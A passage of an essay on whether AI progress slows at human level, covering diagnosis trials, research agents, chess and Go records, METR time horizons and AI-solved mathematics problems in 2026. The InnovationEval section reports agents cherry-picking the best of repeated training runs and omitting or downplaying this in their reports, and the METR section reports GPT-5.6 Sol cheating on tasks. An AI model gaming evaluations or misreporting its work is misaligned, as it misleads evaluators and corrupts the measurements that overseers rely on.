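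The choice of opponents explains more of the result. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole medical teams usually handle the difficult cases, and neither took part. By Cunningham's definitions, the system beat something like the typical physician, but it is unclear whether it beat the best. Most of its ability came from the underlying language models. GPT-5 with a short prompt was right on 78.9% of the difficult cases, and MAI-DxO's coordination of several agents added about four points. The exercise was entirely in writing, and the scores don't measure whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

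### Open-ended research

A diagnosis has a right answer, even if people sometimes record the wrong one, but much research has no right answer to check against until long after the work is done. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks.

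AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers asked each paper's authors for their main research question and gave it to an AI agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results.

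The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their automated reviews had found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They were judging the agents' software as well as the models, so better software around the same models might have used the time more sensibly.

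*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI research task with a numerical result. It asks an agent to invent a training method that improves on a strong existing one. The researchers compare the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and hadn't seen the paper. Each had 3,000 processor-hours for experiments.

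OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed down training. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its results, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

Both agents also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average with no real improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Someone who graded the reports without rerunning the experiments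 would have rewarded the deception, and training on such grades would presumably make it more common.

InnovationEval complicates the divide between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because its final score can be measured exactly. But the agents had no easy way to check an idea, since each one needed a training run, the results were noisy, and the budget allowed few repetitions. In Go, by contrast, a program can test a change in its play over thousands of games. The tasks also differ in length. A persuasive conversation in Hackenburg's experiments lasted about 14 minutes, while the research agents had six days, so some of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe may come from the difficulty of long projects.

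The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The rejected papers come from a single experiment, which can't show a trend, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. The gap could still be growing if models are improving even faster on checkable work.

How much this matters for AI research depends on how much of the research can be checked. Making an existing model run faster has a clear measure, and AI as Normal Technology expects rapid progress there. It doesn't expect that alone to set off explosive progress, because the work that AI can't speed up soon takes most of the time. The usual formula for this is Amdahl's law:

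overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the work that becomes s times faster. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it does 95% of the work a hundred times faster, the speedup is about 17.

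## Whether progress has slowed at human level

If learning slows at human level, programs should improve more slowly after they pass the best people than before. Board games have the longest records for testing this. For most of their history, the strongest programs at chess, draughts and Go relied on search and hand-written rules, so copying human moves played little part in their progress.

### Chess, draughts and Go

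AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, estimated how long computers took to move through the range of human performance in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

| Game | From beginner to superhuman | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
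| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years to the best level of 2020 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 38 years, ending in 1994 | 13 years to perfect play, in 2007 |
| Go | More than 30 years, ending in 2017 | 3 years to the best level of 2020 |

These durations don't show speed, because the table doesn't include how much the programs improved in each period. For chess, ratings allow a rough comparison. AI Impacts puts human ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2,882 for the highest on record, so programs that crossed that range in 49 years gained an average of about 42 points a year. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on LessWrong, uses the yearly list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The best program was rated 1,631 in 1984, and by 2005 the leader, Shredder 9, had passed human level. If it did so at about 2,880, the best programs had gained about 60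 points a year since 1984.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* covers years when chess programs were already above human level. It compares Stockfish 3, released in 2013, with Stockfish 14, released in 2021, and uses two figures for the total gain, 379 and 631 rating points, or about 47 and 79 points a year. Chess programs seem to have improved about as fast above the level of the best human as below it, though small differences between these rates mean little because the rating lists don't share one scale.

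Faster hardware accounts for 189 points of Stockfish's gain, or 30% to 50% of it, and better programming accounts for the rest. The leading program of 1984 ran on a 4-megahertz chip, and the leading program of 2020 ran on a 3.6-gigahertz chip. A steady yearly gain in chess therefore depended partly on chips continuing to get faster at the same pace.

Once a draughts program plays perfectly, it can improve only by exploiting weak opponents better, so its progress would flatten whatever method its programmers used.

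In Go, progress was much faster above human level than below it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, was rated about 1,450 points higher than the version that won that match. But DeepMind had changed both the method and the amount of hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in its match against Fan Hui less than a year later.

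### The length of tasks

Language models have no Elo rating against the best human writers or programmers, so researchers have looked for other scales that run from easy to very hard. METR measures difficulty by time. It finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

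where t is the time a person needs, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 onwards. Over that period, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase each year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, a 6.9-fold increase each year, so growth has sped up.

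METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, so no point on it corresponds to the best living expert. A model that completes half of the two-hour tasks may be better than most people at some of them and very bad at others. Progress on METR's tasks sped up, but we can't tell from the curve when models reached human level.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but we would expect a fall if the older tasks had been too short to measure the full ability of the newest models.

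METR is again running short of tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a single extra success changes a model's score on those long tasks by 20 percentage points. In June 2026 METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At one doubling every 131 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

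### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, released 14 months later.

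The same article dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's measurements to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and tests four measures in all. It finds a clear acceleration in several of them, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

Human experts don't have a score on the index, but we can compare when its progress sped up with when models passed experts on individual tests. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model had outscored doctoral-level experts on GPQA, the set of science questions, which was one of the hardest tests then in use. Progress on the index became faster at about the same time.

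Ord's argument concerns models that learn mainly by imitation, so comparing the groups that gained 14 and 6 points a year comes closer to testing it. The slower group got most of its ability from pretraining, while the faster group added long reinforcement learning on checked answers. The difference fits his view, but a steady 6 points a year for the slower group would not show the slowdown he predicted near human level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a record time. That period does look like a plateau, but as with pretraining loss, the cause may have been OpenAI's trouble scaling up its training.

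### How spending can hide a slowdown

Trends per year also depend on how fast developers increase their spending. Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in computation, and developers multiply their computation by G each year. Then

gain per year = b · log₁₀ G

If G, the factor by which compute grows each year, rises from 3 to 10, the gain per year roughly doubles even though b, the gain from a given proportional increase in compute, has not changed. If b halved as models passed human level while G rose from 3 to 10, the yearly trend would hardly change, and the slowdown would show only in higher spending on compute.

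*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, similarly attributes the fast trend since 2024 largely to a one-off increase in reinforcement learning, which started from a tiny share of the training budget. It predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share. This argument is close to Ord's calculation of how the cost of further increases grows.

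The predicted slowdown was not obvious by late 2026. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of further acceleration significant. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

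### Mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Mathematics shows the top of the human range more clearly than any benchmark, because no living expert has solved its open problems. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* recounts that in July 2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. A year earlier, AlphaProof and its companion system had finished one point short of gold. The contest is for high-school students, though, and a gold medallist is far from the level of a leading research mathematician.

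Ten months later, a model settled a well-known research problem, and others followed quickly.

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Dates from | Company whose model found the solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | OpenAI | False |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Anthropic | False |
| September | Whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 1934 | OpenAI | They can |
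| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | OpenAI and Anthropic | False |
| November | Valiant's conjecture | 1979 | Anthropic | True |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Anthropic | True |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | Mid-20th century | Anthropic | No such subspace need exist |

A new general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

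In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula that the company's Fable model had found. It disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the idea that a certain type of function must also work in reverse. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week, said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, since machines can check far more polynomials than people can.

### Navier–Stokes

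On September 1 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were published in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28 and decided to try it on all the open problems on the list. One of these was whether a fluid that follows the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

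The company also included some problems it considered easier, such as the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. About 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours for the case where no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The successful group of about 10,000 agents had its proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had sent each other 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI had replaced their model with a version that had trained for longer. At a news conference, the company said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

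The central idea came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a cascade that reaches infinite speed. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but the total force for their combined layers was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. The AI supplied a cascade whose total force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

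Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on the same approach with help from several companies' models. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force by August 22. They announced it on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. However, Scientific American notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

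OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the two published it, and it credits them with priority for the Euler equations with a force. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, part of the result would come from models learning from experts at the frontier, which is closer to catch-up growth than it first appears. It would not explain the whole result, since Buckmaster and Alpöge did not yet have a checked proof for Navier–Stokes themselves. On November 20 they published a stronger result than OpenAI's.

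### From October to December

On October 6 OpenAI released 706 significant results, by the count in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

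The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted the same month. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding settings for a set of switches that satisfy a list of rules, grows exponentially with the number of switches. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an OpenAI model found a faster algorithm on October 16 and OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. The algorithm takes less than exponential time even though it counts all the solutions. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that an Anthropic model reached an almost identical proof on the same day.

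Two companies' models found the same argument on the same day, which suggests that any model at that level could have found the proof and that luck played a small part. It may also mean that the ingredients were already in the literature both models were trained on. Few people had reason to look for such an algorithm, because hundreds of studies assumed the hypothesis was true. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent doubter, told AFP in an interview that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

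On November 20, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. He had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). His announcement, reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how they divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a matching situation for the real problem. Claude then went further than he had. In one step, it proposed repeating a certain construction about √X times for a sum over the numbers up to X, and Alpöge expected that many repetitions to astonish other mathematicians.

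The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, but Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments. Keating's first impression was that it used completely different ideas from the quasi-Riemann proof.

The speed surprised forecasters. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and one week before the announcement forecasters predicted 2035. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. People who expected progress to slow at the hardest problems, or who extended a slower trend, made predictions that were years too late.

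In the same month an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture that there is no efficient way to compute the permanent of a grid of numbers, although there is one for its close relative, the determinant. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the 70-page proof has a version in Lean. On December 2 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of that space into itself. Another internal Claude model built a transformation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and passed it through three separate proof checkers.

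### Did checking and search remove the slowdown?

AI took 10 months to go from winning a gold medal in a high-school mathematics contest to solving a problem that no mathematician had been able to solve, and another six to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Chess programs took about 49 years to get through the human range. If progress in mathematics slowed near the level of the best experts, the slowdown was too short to notice.

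However, mathematics has no equivalent of an Elo rating, and the companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, commented on the unit distance conjecture and a 50-year-old problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved soon afterwards. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he said that both were much easier than expected and needed no big new theories. He expected AI to solve more problems that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief", but thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems.

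The later results weaken that argument without fully answering it. The Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann proofs fit Bloom's description, since both rest on existing ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits less easily, because many mathematicians believed it would need new mathematics. Whether it did will remain unclear until someone understands the proof's 17 million lines of code.

Five of the seven results in the table also settle a question with a single construction, such as an arrangement of points, a fluid flow or an algorithm. Valiant's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis required a proof that no exception exists, which is usually harder to reach by trying many candidates. AI solved both in November, so the early run of counterexamples may reflect which problems models could solve first rather than the limit of what they could solve.

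These successes don't contradict Ord's claim, which is about imitation, not learning from checked results, but they do count against any general barrier at human level. It is less clear that checking and heavy search were responsible for them. In the Navier–Stokes run, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version only after the other agents had found the proof, so Lean confirmed the proof but didn't guide the search for it. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had no special search system.

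Search did help in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. In August an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. According to Anthropic, this produced a new partial result. The whole effort took 31 million output tokens, about a four-thousandth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Three months later a person and a newer model had a full proof of the hypothesis.

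Verifiers may matter more during training, when they check millions of attempts, than during the search for any one proof. That would help explain why a general-purpose model could do research mathematics without a proof checker. Better pretraining probably also helped.

Progress outside mathematics and programming is much less well recorded. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as it did on its four measures. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish verifiable from open-ended work.

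Easy checking may not be enough by itself. A board game has rules and a result, as a proof does, but models struggle to improve on EBR-bench, which Epoch AI introduced in July 2026 and which tests whether a model gets better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero did become superhuman, but it needed millions of games, whereas a person learning a new board game improves after a few.
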